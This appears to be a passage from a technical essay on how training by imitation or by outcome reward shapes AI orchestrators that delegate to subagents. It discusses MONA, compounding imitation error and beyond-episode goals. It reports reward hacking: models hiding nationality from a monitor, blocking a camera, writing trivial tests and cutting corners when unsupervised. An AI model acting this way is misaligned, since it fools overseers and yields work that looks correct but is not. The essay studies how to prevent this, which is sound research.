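Imitation also trains the orchestrator to copy details that don't matter. Suppose the engineer opens 70 per cent of assignments with a greeting. The orchestrator learns to greet subagents 70 per cent of the time, because a mismatch in greetings raises the loss just as a mismatch in criteria does. If greetings have no effect on the work, outcome reward does not, on average, change how often the orchestrator uses them.

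Imitation can still be written as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. Suppose the orchestrator chooses a call in one of the engineer's situations. It gets a reward of 1/πθ(a*|s) if it chooses the engineer's call a* and zero otherwise, and nothing that happens later counts. It chooses a* with probability πθ(a*|s), which cancels the reward, so the average update is ∇log πθ(a*|s), the imitation gradient. *implied utilities of simulators are broad dense and shallow*, a companion essay, reaches a similar conclusion by taking reward shaping to its limit, where every output has its own informative reward. The methods therefore lie on a scale, ordered by how much of what happens after an action counts towards its reward. Training on a judge's approval of each step, the subject of the next section, lies near the short end.

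### The gap between the score and the work

Outcome reward favours a call for what happens after it, so it pushes the orchestrator to shape later steps. This pressure produces strict criteria as much as loose ones, because the orchestrator earns nothing for the criteria themselves. They affect its reward only through the subagent's work and the final check. *instrumentality makes agents agenty* draws a comparison with a game that takes thousands of moves to reach its first reward, so nearly everything a successful player learns has to be an intermediate step.

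The pressure does harm when the score does not match the intended result. In the receipts job, the same algorithm gives +0.036 with one score and −0.009 with the other. As with the deleted tests, this can happen even if the orchestrator is not aiming at the reward.

Closing part of the gap may not be enough. Suppose the company audits passing work and sets the score to 0 when it finds a wrong module. If the audits catch a share c of the wrong passes, loose criteria earn 0.9 − 0.5c on average, against 0.5 for strict ones. Loose criteria score higher until c reaches 0.8, so a company that catches three out of four wrong passes is still training its orchestrator to write loose criteria. If each caught wrong pass scores −1 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 0.4.

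In a Stanford example, a simulated humanoid earns reward for moving forward. In one batch of early attempts, it variously falls forwards, falls backwards, stands still, takes a small step before falling backwards, and takes a large step back followed by small steps forward. The update encourages it to fall forwards. Walking would earn more, but the humanoid has not walked yet, and the update can strengthen only what it already does at least occasionally.

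The gradient towards loose criteria likewise depends on how often the orchestrator writes them. It is 0.036 when the orchestrator writes them in 10 per cent of attempts, about 0.0004 at 0.1 per cent, and zero if it never writes them. The examples it copied before reinforcement learning therefore affect what it can learn from outcome reward.

### Copying only the episodes that succeed

Trainers often discard demonstrations that ended badly. This brings the result back into imitation, even though the loss still has no term for it.

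For example, in 1,000 of the engineer's episodes, 100 used loose criteria, of which 90 passed, and 900 used strict criteria, of which 450 passed. Loose criteria therefore appear in 90 of the 540 passing episodes, or 16.7 per cent, and an orchestrator that copies those 540 perfectly will use loose criteria at the same rate. If the trainer then runs this orchestrator and trains it on its own passes, the share rises to 26.5 per cent. Each round multiplies the odds of loose against strict criteria by the ratio of the two pass rates, 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

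| Rounds of filtering and copying | Loose criteria, keeping passes | Pass rate | Correct | Loose criteria, keeping only correct work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 54.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 56.7% | 48.3% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 26.5% | 60.6% | 47.4% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 67.7% | 77.1% | 43.2% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 89.0% | 40.2% | 1.2% |

When the model trains on its own attempts, the gradient at the start of each round points in exactly the same direction as the policy gradient. R is 1 for the episodes the trainer keeps and 0 for the rest, so the average of ∇log π over the kept episodes is the policy gradient divided by the pass rate. In the first round that is 0.036/0.54, or 0.067, which is the difference between 16.7 and 10 per cent.

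With the filter, the orchestrator passes more often than the engineer after a single round, although its work is correct less often. Stanford's slides list "Cannot outperform demonstrator" as a drawback of imitation, which holds when the orchestrator copies everything.

Filtering a fixed set of demonstrations shifts the model once, and the share keeps rising only if the model's own output goes back through the filter. *Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) filtered once, before a second stage of reinforcement learning. Its orchestrator copied 61,201 episodes in which a stronger model's final answer had passed a check. The training data also left out every task that an initial version of the orchestrator could already solve. Because the check compared answers with known solutions and ran code in a sandbox, passing it was probably much closer to being correct than in the receipts job.

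*Kimi K2.5* comes closer to a loop, though in its training on images rather than in orchestration. The Kimi Team took episodes from outcome-based reinforcement learning on visual tasks and used them for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on the attempts that pass. The team then used these examples in later rounds of reinforcement learning, and calls this a self-improving data pipeline.

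An orchestrator that a developer reports training by imitation may still have been under outcome pressure, depending on which examples the developer kept and what test they used to select them.

### Copying a demonstrator that pursues goals

Imitation can also pass on goal pursuit without any filter if the demonstrator pursues goals. Suppose two engineers each write loose criteria in 10 per cent of jobs. One does it at random. The other checks whether anyone will review the module and writes loose criteria only when nobody will, which happens in 10 per cent of jobs.

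An orchestrator copying the second engineer could write loose criteria in 10 per cent of jobs without looking for a review, and its loss would average about 0.325 per choice. If it learned to check for a review first, the loss would fall to zero. The imitation loss therefore pushes it towards the engineer's rule, which responds to consequences because the choice depends on whether someone will check the work. Judged by behaviour, this is consequentialist goal pursuit, even though the loss does not measure results.

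How much the orchestrator learns from the engineer depends on how varied the examples are. If every unreviewed job in the records was also small, the orchestrator might learn to write loose criteria for small jobs and keep doing so even when someone was going to review them, copying the engineer's behaviour but missing the aim. With more varied jobs, fewer such shortcuts fit the data, and predicting the engineer's next call starts to require something like the engineer's own reasoning about what will happen.

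Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) write in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that supervised learning can teach qualities such as coherence and factual reliability, but does not optimise them directly unless the examples represent them well enough. The same should hold for planning.

Both LessWrong essays treat pure predictors as promising for safety, because training gives them little reason to take intermediate steps of their own, but their author accepts that such a predictor can still simulate an agent that takes such steps. A commenter on *implied utilities of simulators are broad dense and shallow* imagines a model that imitates a committee of ten smart people talking at a thousand times human speed, with a network connection. The author agrees that the danger is real, and argues that prompting or fine-tuning can bring out longer-term goals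 in the character the model imitates, even if the predictor has none. The distinction between predictor and character is only limited reassurance for an orchestrator, because its delegation calls go to real subagents either way.

The distinction matters more for how far goal pursuit can grow. An orchestrator that faithfully copies the second engineer will write loose criteria in unreviewed jobs as often as the engineer does, but training doesn't push it to look for other ways past a check. Outcome reward reinforces any new way past the check that the orchestrator happens to try.

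Beyond-episode goals are harder to copy, because they may show little in recorded behaviour. Suppose a consultant makes the payments code needlessly complicated to win next year's maintenance contract. An orchestrator trained on the consultant's calls would also make code complicated, but it could do so without representing the contract, and its loss would be the same either way. If the demonstrator is a model trained on outcomes, as K3's teachers appear to have been, it could pass on whatever it learned from that training, but only as far as its recorded behaviour shows it.

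### Small mistakes in long jobs

Imitation can also fail because the model learns only from situations the demonstrator reached. Its first mistake may put it somewhere it has no example to copy, and there it is likely to make more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the resulting extra cost. If the model errs with probability ε per step in the demonstrator's situations, and each step can cost at most 1, the total extra cost over T steps can be as high as T²ε.

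*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally explains how an imitating model's mistakes compound. If the model errs with probability ε at each step, its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and a model that never recovers loses that step and all later ones. With an error rate of 1 per cent, such a model loses about one call on average in a job of 14 calls and about 65 in a job of 140. If it recovered after each mistake, it would lose 0.14 and 1.4 on average.

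Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The trainer runs the learner, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the examples, and trains again. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the learner's loss beyond the expert's grows in proportion to the task's length rather than its square. They tested the method on a racing game, *Super Mario Bros.*, and handwriting recognition. For an orchestrator, the engineer would have to say how to continue from each situation the model's mistakes had created, which is slow work when a job has hundreds of calls.

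Compounding error seems to give developers a strong reason to switch to outcome reward as jobs get longer, because reinforcement learning trains the model in the situations it gets itself into. Foster and colleagues weaken that reason. They prove that, for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, imitation with the loss given above falls short of the expert's average score by at most

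8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the highest total reward an episode can earn, n is the number of expert episodes, |Π| is the number of different behaviours the model could have learned, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task does not appear in the bound, and with an outcome reward of 0 or 1, R is 1 however many calls the task takes.

The proof counts episodes instead of calls. A copy that makes the same choice as the expert at every step earns the same reward, and one that departs anywhere loses at most R. So the expected loss is at most R times the probability that the copy departs during an episode. That probability is the same whether the expert or the copy is acting, since the two runs are identical until the first difference. The unfamiliar situations the copy reaches after departing therefore add nothing to the bound.

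The receipts engineer is not consistent in this way, sometimes choosing strict criteria and sometimes loose. For experts like that, Foster and colleagues' bound shrinks more slowly, and halving the shortfall takes about four times as many episodes. The bound still does not grow with episode length as long as the total reward is bounded.

The result requires the model to use the same weights at every step, as language models do, and to be able to represent the expert's behaviour. Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to copy experts of the same design on tasks of varying length. Length made no significant difference for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game *Beamrider*, and only a slight difference for a small racing car. In the last test, the model had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Its error rose clearly with length, because the expert needed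 a more complex network to handle longer series.

Managing subagents is probably more like the bracket task than the walking figure. A longer job has more assignments open at once, and the orchestrator must track which ones depend on others and deal with them all before it finishes. A small model copying a much stronger one may also be unable to represent everything the stronger one does. In those cases imitation could still get worse with length, but the cause would be the complexity of the work. Adding more steps of the same kind would not by itself force a developer to use outcome reward.

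### Mixing the two

Developers who use outcome reward usually begin with imitation, as Moonshot does. Cui and colleagues apply both methods only to the text that the orchestrator itself wrote, not to what the subagents returned. Imitation sets how often the orchestrator tries each way of delegating, and reinforcement learning then adjusts those frequencies according to the score.

Some trainers limit how far the second stage can move the model. Lambert describes the common method, a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. A frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning serves as the reference. In the receipts job, with passing rewarded and a penalty of strength β (beta), training settles where

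odds of loose criteria = (0.1/0.9) · e^(0.4/β)

The orchestrator writes loose criteria 14.2 per cent of the time with β at 1, close to the engineer's 10 per cent, and 85.8 per cent of the time with β at 0.1. Lambert notes that this penalty has become less common as developers have moved to rewards that a program can verify, and that many developers turn it off entirely.

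## Experiments that shorten the optimisation horizon

Another way to limit outcome reward is to keep the task and the rewards fixed and change only how many later rewards count towards each action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The training is myopic because each action gets credit only for its own reward. The approval is non-myopic because that reward includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a program or another model.

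### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards up to the end of the episode. In situation sᵢ, MONA favours the action a that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Here rᴵ is the action's immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, which the overseer gives without seeing what the action leads to. Leaving out the later rewards is the same as setting γ to 0.

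In the receipts job, suppose a reviewer reads the acceptance criteria before any work starts and scores strict criteria 0.8 and loose ones 0.5. The repaired module then earns 1 if it passes, and the pass rates are the same as before.

| Criteria | Reviewer's score | Average reward from the later check | Ordinary objective, γ = 1 | MONA objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
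| Loose | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training favours loose criteria even though the reviewer scores them lower, because the reward from the later check more than offsets the lower score. Under MONA, the later check has no effect on how the orchestrator learns to write criteria.

Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward only because at least two of its steps work together. An orchestrator does this when it writes loose criteria and later accepts a crude repair. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step hacking, but it does nothing about single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward by itself.

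Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper formalises the difference between the objectives using control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if its action can change that quantity and thereby change the agent's score. Under ordinary training, a delegation call changes the state of the code, which affects every later state and reward. All of those rewards count towards the agent's score, so it has a control incentive over all of these later states and rewards. A MONA agent has a control incentive only over the present state, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof uses a causal diagram to show that later rewards are not part of the MONA agent's score and do not affect anything that is.

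The theorem describes the training objective, and a trained model can still depart from it. A step that sets up a hack may earn approval for other reasons, and the model would then learn it by accident. Other training may also have given the model a tendency to hack that this reward doesn't encourage. A MONA agent also still has an incentive to impress the overseer.

Nor does a short horizon stop a model from thinking far ahead. For any approval score M(s, a), there is an ordinary reward

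R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

for which training over the full horizon favours exactly the same actions. Here s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions available there. If approval reflects good predictions about the distant future, a model can score well by learning to make those predictions itself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval, MONA finds the best strategy for the whole task. The protection comes from the source of the foresight: a strategy earns approval only if the overseer expects it to help.

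### Tests on code, loans and a camera

The researchers compared the two methods in three settings. They gave both methods the same supervision, so that only the horizon differed.

| Setting | What learns | Steps per episode | Training runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code | Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model | 2 | 10 |
| Loan decisions | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2 | 5 |
| Gridworld with a camera | A calculated table of the best moves; separately, a small neural network | Up to 50 | 10 for the network |

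In the coding setting, the model first writes ten test cases for a short programming problem. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash grades whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the problem. The model then writes the program, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers measured real quality with separate tests not used in training.

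After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was writing the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorts. The ordinary model ended with a higher training score than the MONA model but a lower score on the separate tests, though Farquhar and colleagues report these scores only as curves.

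The repeated test was valid and correct, so under the grader's rules it deserved the same full marks as ten varied tests. MONA removed the incentive to write trivial tests but did not reward varied ones. The variety presumably came from tendencies Gemini already had, and a model with worse tendencies might not have done as well. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had also told the model to act as a bad programmer, and they believe this subtly affected what it tried.

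In the loan setting, the model summarises an invented application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. A frozen Flash model reads the summary and penalises any reference to nationality. The researchers biased the data so that the correct decision matches the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and nationality every time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

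The MONA model scored about 0.4 and the ordinary model scored higher, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1 for both. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. Through ordinary training, the model had learned to encode the nationality in its summary in a way the monitor did not detect.

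In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, which made it reward mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still concealed nationality, so pressure from the monitor cannot explain the concealment. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality, and that this reluctance shaped what it tried.

The gridworld, called Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four board with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want it to push in only one box, after which a camera detects the box and ends the episode. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in, for almost 2 points. In the designers' scoring, which training does not use, the second box cancels the point for the first.

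The agent learned to block the camera under ordinary training and to push in one box under MONA. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for the neural network. After ordinary training, 91.5 per cent of episodes were hacks and 7.7 per cent went as intended. After MONA, none were hacks and 99.9 per cent went as intended. The overseer was close to ideal, because its approval came from a calculated solution to the intended task.

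MONA also removed the hack from a network that began training with it. In one set of runs, training started from a network that always blocked the camera, and it learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a network starting from scratch. This matters for orchestrators because the demonstrations they copy before reinforcement learning may already contain shortcuts.

In all three settings, letting later rewards count was enough to produce a hack that MONA avoided. This is direct evidence for claim (b), that outcome reward teaches a model to do whatever raises the score within the episode. Nothing in these settings continues after the episode, so the results are not evidence for or against claim (c).

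### Horizons between one step and the whole episode

A trainer can choose a horizon between one step and the full episode. Under what Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia, an action gets credit for the rewards of the next M steps plus the overseer's approval of the position reached after them. Unlike discounting alone, this method counts nearby rewards almost fully and excludes rewards after a fixed point.

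The gridworld experiments used horizons from 1 to 50 moves. For each horizon, a backward calculation found the best move from every position, and each extra round added one move of foresight. With short horizons and poor approval, the agent often failed to get a box into the hole. With longer horizons it did the task as intended more often, and with even longer ones it blocked the camera. This order makes sense because blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes takes more moves than pushing in one.

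The horizons at which these stages began depended on the quality of the approval. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon that gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided the hack better than with very noisy approval.

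They also made the hack harder by requiring two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one. The more boxes it took, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A developer who knew the length of the shortest hack could set the horizon just below it. But nobody knows that length in advance, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious estimate.

A longer horizon does not always improve the score. In a small constructed decision problem, an agent that looked one step ahead earned 91, the best possible total. An agent that looked two steps ahead earned −91, because it gave up a good path for one that looked better over two steps but then turned out badly.

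### When approval depends on results

An overseer could try to judge an action more accurately by seeing what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan setting. After the model wrote its summary, a frozen model used it to make the loan decision, and the score of that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, but the model again learned the hack, writing summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality.

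MONA had removed any reason for the model to cooperate with its own later steps, but this kind of approval gave it a reason to influence the frozen model instead. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, not on what happens afterwards.

The MONA paper lists six ways of constructing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer judges whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally. Next, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. In less safe versions, the overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, or simulates the rest of the task. In the least safe, the overseer waits for the real result and assigns credit exactly as ordinary training would, so MONA becomes equivalent to it.

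This matters particularly for orchestrators, because their subagents are often frozen models. If the overseer decides whether to approve a delegation call after reading the subagent's report or running tests on its work, a careless assignment that leads the subagent to delete tests may earn high approval. To avoid this, the overseer would have to judge the assignment before the subagent starts, without the evidence that makes it easiest to judge.

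### An overseer that has to learn

A real overseer would not have a calculated solution to consult, so Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the gridworld with two simple classifiers trained on sample moves. One estimated the chance that a move was part of intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it was part of hacking. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

In the best run with this learned overseer, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes, against 99.9 per cent with ideal approval. Its average true score was −0.363. An agent that wanders for all 50 moves without getting a box into the hole scores −0.5, so this one was probably wandering most of the time. Blocking the camera takes many moves, and the agent had probably learned too little to do it. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with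 about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once.

The result is therefore weak evidence that a learned overseer prevents hacking. It shows mainly that the agent did not learn the task from this overseer in the time available. Heath says longer training might produce either a capable agent that behaves well or one that finds and exploits mistakes in the classifiers.

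### From two steps to a team of subagents

The language models in these experiments made two decisions per episode, and neither assigned work to another agent. The repair job has fourteen delegation calls, and a call can affect the result through many later ones. Farquhar and colleagues did try a multi-agent setting, in which two models bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. Under ordinary training, the bidders tried such arrangements but did not settle on any, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

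Approving every call would also take a lot of human time. If a reviewer spent three minutes on each of the fourteen calls, eight attempts at the repair job would take 5.6 hours of reviewing, for one round of training on one task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, reports that researchers used 800,000 human labels of single steps to train a model that grades mathematical reasoning. Another model could do the reviewing, but the orchestrator would then learn to exploit that model's blind spots.

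Shortening the optimisation horizon can make an orchestrator less capable. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that, for training on step rewards to still lead to the best final outcome, every action that is best by the step rewards must also be best for the outcome. Suppose an orchestrator finds an unusual way to split the payments repair that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while the usual split succeeds 40 per cent. If the reviewer finds the usual split more sensible, training on approval teaches the worse one. Ties also cause problems, as when the grader gave trivial and varied tests equal marks.

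Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. Expert players thought it was a mistake until the game was over, and an overseer approving each move would probably have discouraged it. They advise against training current systems with MONA and recommend better monitoring instead. They developed MONA for later systems whose strategies people may be unable to evaluate. MONA can still do better than copying an expert. They prove that if the approval for each action equals the score an expert would go on to get after it, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert.

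Managing a team may be especially hard to judge one call at a time. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training models to find the first wrong step in a piece of work. The gains were smaller and less consistent on agent tasks than in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that agents often fail by leaving something out, gathering too little evidence or exploring to no purpose, which may not show up as a clearly wrong step. If an orchestrator never assigns anyone to check the receipts, each of its fourteen calls can still look sensible.

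Single-step hacking also remains possible. In the coding setting, a model can use one step to write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that operate phone screens, where step-by-step scoring leads them to exploit the scorer's biases without making real progress. To limit single-step hacking, Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. A delegation call is a large step by this standard, because one assignment can set off a hundred steps of work by a subagent.

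Later work has tested a related change on longer tasks, but not MONA itself. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of gridworlds, with episodes of up to 50 steps. In one gridworld, taking a shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is present, and the models learned to take it when the supervisor was away. The largest model reached about 40 on the visible score and about 25 on a hidden score that counts the shortcut as a violation.

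Çağatan and Zhao then replaced a method that scores whole attempts, as Moonshot's does, with one that also compares different actions taken from the same position. This made no difference in the two gridworlds where they tried it. They explain that the models found the shortcut immediately and never tried the safe route, so there was nothing to compare the shortcut with. The new method still gave each action credit for what came later, so it did not shorten the horizon.

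Another of their gridworlds shows that a hack can be short even when the episode is long. The agent is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns points for crossing arrows on the way. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, and the two largest scored about 22 on the visible score and close to 0 on the hidden one, where completing laps would earn about 50. The loop earns points within two moves, so a horizon of two moves is long enough to learn it. An overseer who penalised each backward step would probably do more to stop it than a shorter horizon would.

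## Episode length and how far ahead training makes a model care

In the camera gridworld, one agent made every move, an episode lasted at most 50 moves, and the reward depended only on what happened during the episode, so a single number described its length. An orchestrator's job has several lengths, which can differ by a factor of a hundred, and a developer who describes training tasks as "long-horizon" could mean any of them.

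### Four lengths of one job

The table measures the payments repair in four ways, using the invented step counts from the calculation of critical steps.

| Length | What it measures | The payments repair |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's decisions | Steps the orchestrator takes itself | 7 |
| Total steps | Steps by the orchestrator and every subagent | 278 |
| Elapsed time | How long the job takes with subagents working in parallel | 58 critical steps, or about an hour at a minute each |
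| Reward span | How long after an action its consequences can still affect the score | A few days if the company scores Friday's test run, a month if it scores customer complaints |

Each of these can change while the others stay the same. For example, ten extra subagents would add hundreds of steps to the total, but the orchestrator would make no more decisions than before. Waiting a month for complaints would lengthen the reward span without adding any steps.

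Developers usually publish the total number of steps across all agents. Zhang cites up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for Kimi K2.5. The orchestrator's share depends on the task. Moonshot capped the orchestrator at 15 steps on BrowseComp and at 100 on WideSearch, a benchmark of broad information gathering, where each subagent could also take up to 100.

The Kimi Team measured the elapsed time K2.5 needed to reach a given score on WideSearch. As the target score rose from 30 to 70 per cent, a single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to more than 7 times the baseline, while the team of subagents stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times. None of these figures measures the reward span, which depends on when the developer stops looking at consequences.

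### Treating a delegated job as one action

Reinforcement learning has had a theory of actions with very different durations since the 1990s. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) call such an action an option. An option consists of the situations in which an agent can start it, a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and a rule for when it ends. Their option for opening a door is available only when there is a door. The agent reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends when the agent recognises that the door is open. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so the theory extends ordinary reinforcement learning (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

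A delegation call looks much like an option. The subagent and its assignment supply the rule for choosing actions, and the option ends when the subagent reports back. The main difference is that agents in the 1999 theory choose from a fixed list, while an orchestrator creates a new option whenever it writes an assignment.

Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses only among options, and runs each one to its end, faces a semi-Markov decision process, which is a decision problem where actions take varying amounts of time. To choose well, the agent needs to know where an option is likely to leave it, how much reward it will collect on the way and how long the option will take, but not what happens inside the option.

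They illustrated the benefit with a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. When the agent planned in single moves, each round of calculation extended its knowledge of the goal by one cell. When it planned with options that led to a hallway, two rounds were enough to find the best route from every cell. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not reach it, so the agent needed single moves too. An orchestrator that can only delegate, like the one in AOrchestra, likewise depends on what its subagents can do.

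Delegation also seems to make training discount a distant reward much less. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a reward 1,500 steps away keeps less than a millionth of its weight. If the trainer counts only the orchestrator's decisions, and the same reward is 15 decisions away, it keeps 86 per cent.

The theory of options does not count that way, however. It gives the value of starting option o in situation s as

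Q(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ · V(s′) ]

where k is the number of steps the option takes, s′ is the situation in which it ends, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from there. A subagent that works for 100 steps therefore shrinks all later rewards by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or to about 37 per cent, just as 100 separate actions would. The 86 per cent figure holds only if the trainer counts each delegation as one step, however long the subagent works.

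In the payments repair, the choice of clock makes a large difference:

| What counts as one step | Steps in the job | Weight of a reward that many steps away, with γ at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Each decision by the orchestrator | 7 | 93% |
| Each critical step | 58 | 56% |
| Each step by any agent | 278 | 6% |

The critical-step row comes closest to the theory if we treat a group of parallel subagents as a single option that ends when the slowest subagent finishes.

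Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hand Off*, apply the theory to language models that pass work along a chain, such as a planner, a coder and a tester. Each agent sees only the work it receives and its own private notes. When an agent hands over, its successor estimates how well the rest of the job will go and sends back that estimate, b. The first agent then learns from

R + γ^τ · b

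where R is the reward collected during its turn and τ is the number of steps the turn lasted. Some of the agents can be frozen language models that learn only whom to hand over to. In four sets of tests, including mathematical reasoning and programming, the method did as well as one that could see everything. An agent can therefore learn from the end of a long job without seeing any of the steps in between.

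However, such systems may perform well for reasons other than having fewer decisions between an action and its reward. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) compares two kinds of agent on NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. The simple agent improved as its γ rose to 0.9995 and collapsed beyond that, probably because its estimates of future reward became too noisy. The other agent had a controller that chose among lower-level behaviours, and changing the controller's γ hardly affected the agent's score. Even with the controller's γ near 0.99, this agent beat the simple agent at 0.9995. This casts doubt on the idea that the controller helps by assigning credit over longer periods. If the same is true of orchestrators, good coordination is weak evidence that their training assigns credit over long periods.

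### Training without a discount

All of this assumes a discount, but most language models are trained without one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that developers commonly set the discount factor γ to 1 because every episode ends after a finite number of steps. Kimi's published loss has no discount either. Without a discount, every step gets full weight however time is measured, so delegation doesn't change how much a later reward counts.

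Language-model training usually treats each token as a step, which is one reason to avoid a discount. With γ at 0.99 per token, writing a single 200-token assignment would reduce the weight of everything after it to 13 per cent. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes an alternative that counts a whole turn as one step.

A discount also changes what the model learns to do. In an experiment in *GEM* (2025), a small language model had to guess a number from 1 to 50 and was told after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. With a lower γ, the model took fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 needed when each guess halves the remaining range. Methods that only compare the scores of whole attempts cannot use a discount in this way, so people who train with them adjust the maximum number of turns instead.

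According to *ProCredit* (2026), each extra turn reduces the credit of earlier turns by a fraction (1 − γ) of the discounted value of the rewards still to come. That fraction is 5 per cent when γ is 0.95 and zero when γ is 1. Suppose the payments repair succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the orchestrator could spend one more turn having a fresh subagent check the receipts. With γ at 0.95, the check increases the credit of earlier turns only if it raises the success rate above 63.2 per cent. With γ at 1, any increase is enough. A discount therefore discourages careful checking as well as slow schemes.

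Without a discount, the reward span determines how late an outcome can occur and still affect an update. If the company scores the repair after a month, the update for the first delegation call gives a complaint on day 30 as much weight as a test that failed within an hour.

### Consequences that no update reaches

Carlsmith uses "incentivized episode" for the period whose consequences can change the weights. He distinguishes it from the "intuitive episode", the unit a developer finds natural, such as one game or one conversation.

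Carlsmith applies this to a model trained in episodes a month long. Training punishes the model for ignoring consequences three weeks away, but puts no direct pressure on it to care about distant galaxies in the year five trillion. If the model gives up reward within the month for the sake of those galaxies, training penalises it. A model that cares about them can avoid this penalty by performing well in order to protect that goal. The same argument applies to episodes of five minutes or a year.

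Training can still produce a goal that it does not directly reward. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about the next trillion. A longer-range goal could earn more reward than a shorter one, for instance if it is simpler and leaves the model more capacity for the task. Carlsmith still counts such a goal as beyond-episode, because its consequences after the episode never affect a training update.

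Carlsmith suspects that longer episodes make such goals more likely because a model may need more than the goal itself to act on it. He doubts that a model has a general engine for achieving goals in which training can simply replace one goal with another. If its goal-directedness is messier than that, it also needs suitable habits of attention, beliefs and rules of thumb about the future. A model trained on month-long episodes would have had more practice reasoning about distant consequences and would predict them better. It might also spend more time thinking about events after the episode and then come to care about them, though he calls this especially speculative.

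He also has a hunch, which he cannot justify, that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about five minutes. He considered whether training might favor a longer limit because it is simpler for a model to represent, but he was not sure that "five minutes" and "a month" differ much in simplicity.

The reasons he can state apply mainly to the reward span. A job with 1,500 steps that the developer scores within an hour gives an orchestrator a lot of practice at coordination but almost none at predicting what will happen a month later. If the job has only seven decisions but is scored on a month of complaints, the orchestrator mostly practices prediction instead. By this reasoning, a developer who delays the score should worry more about beyond-episode goals than one who adds subagents. Nobody has tested this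 by varying the span while holding the job fixed.

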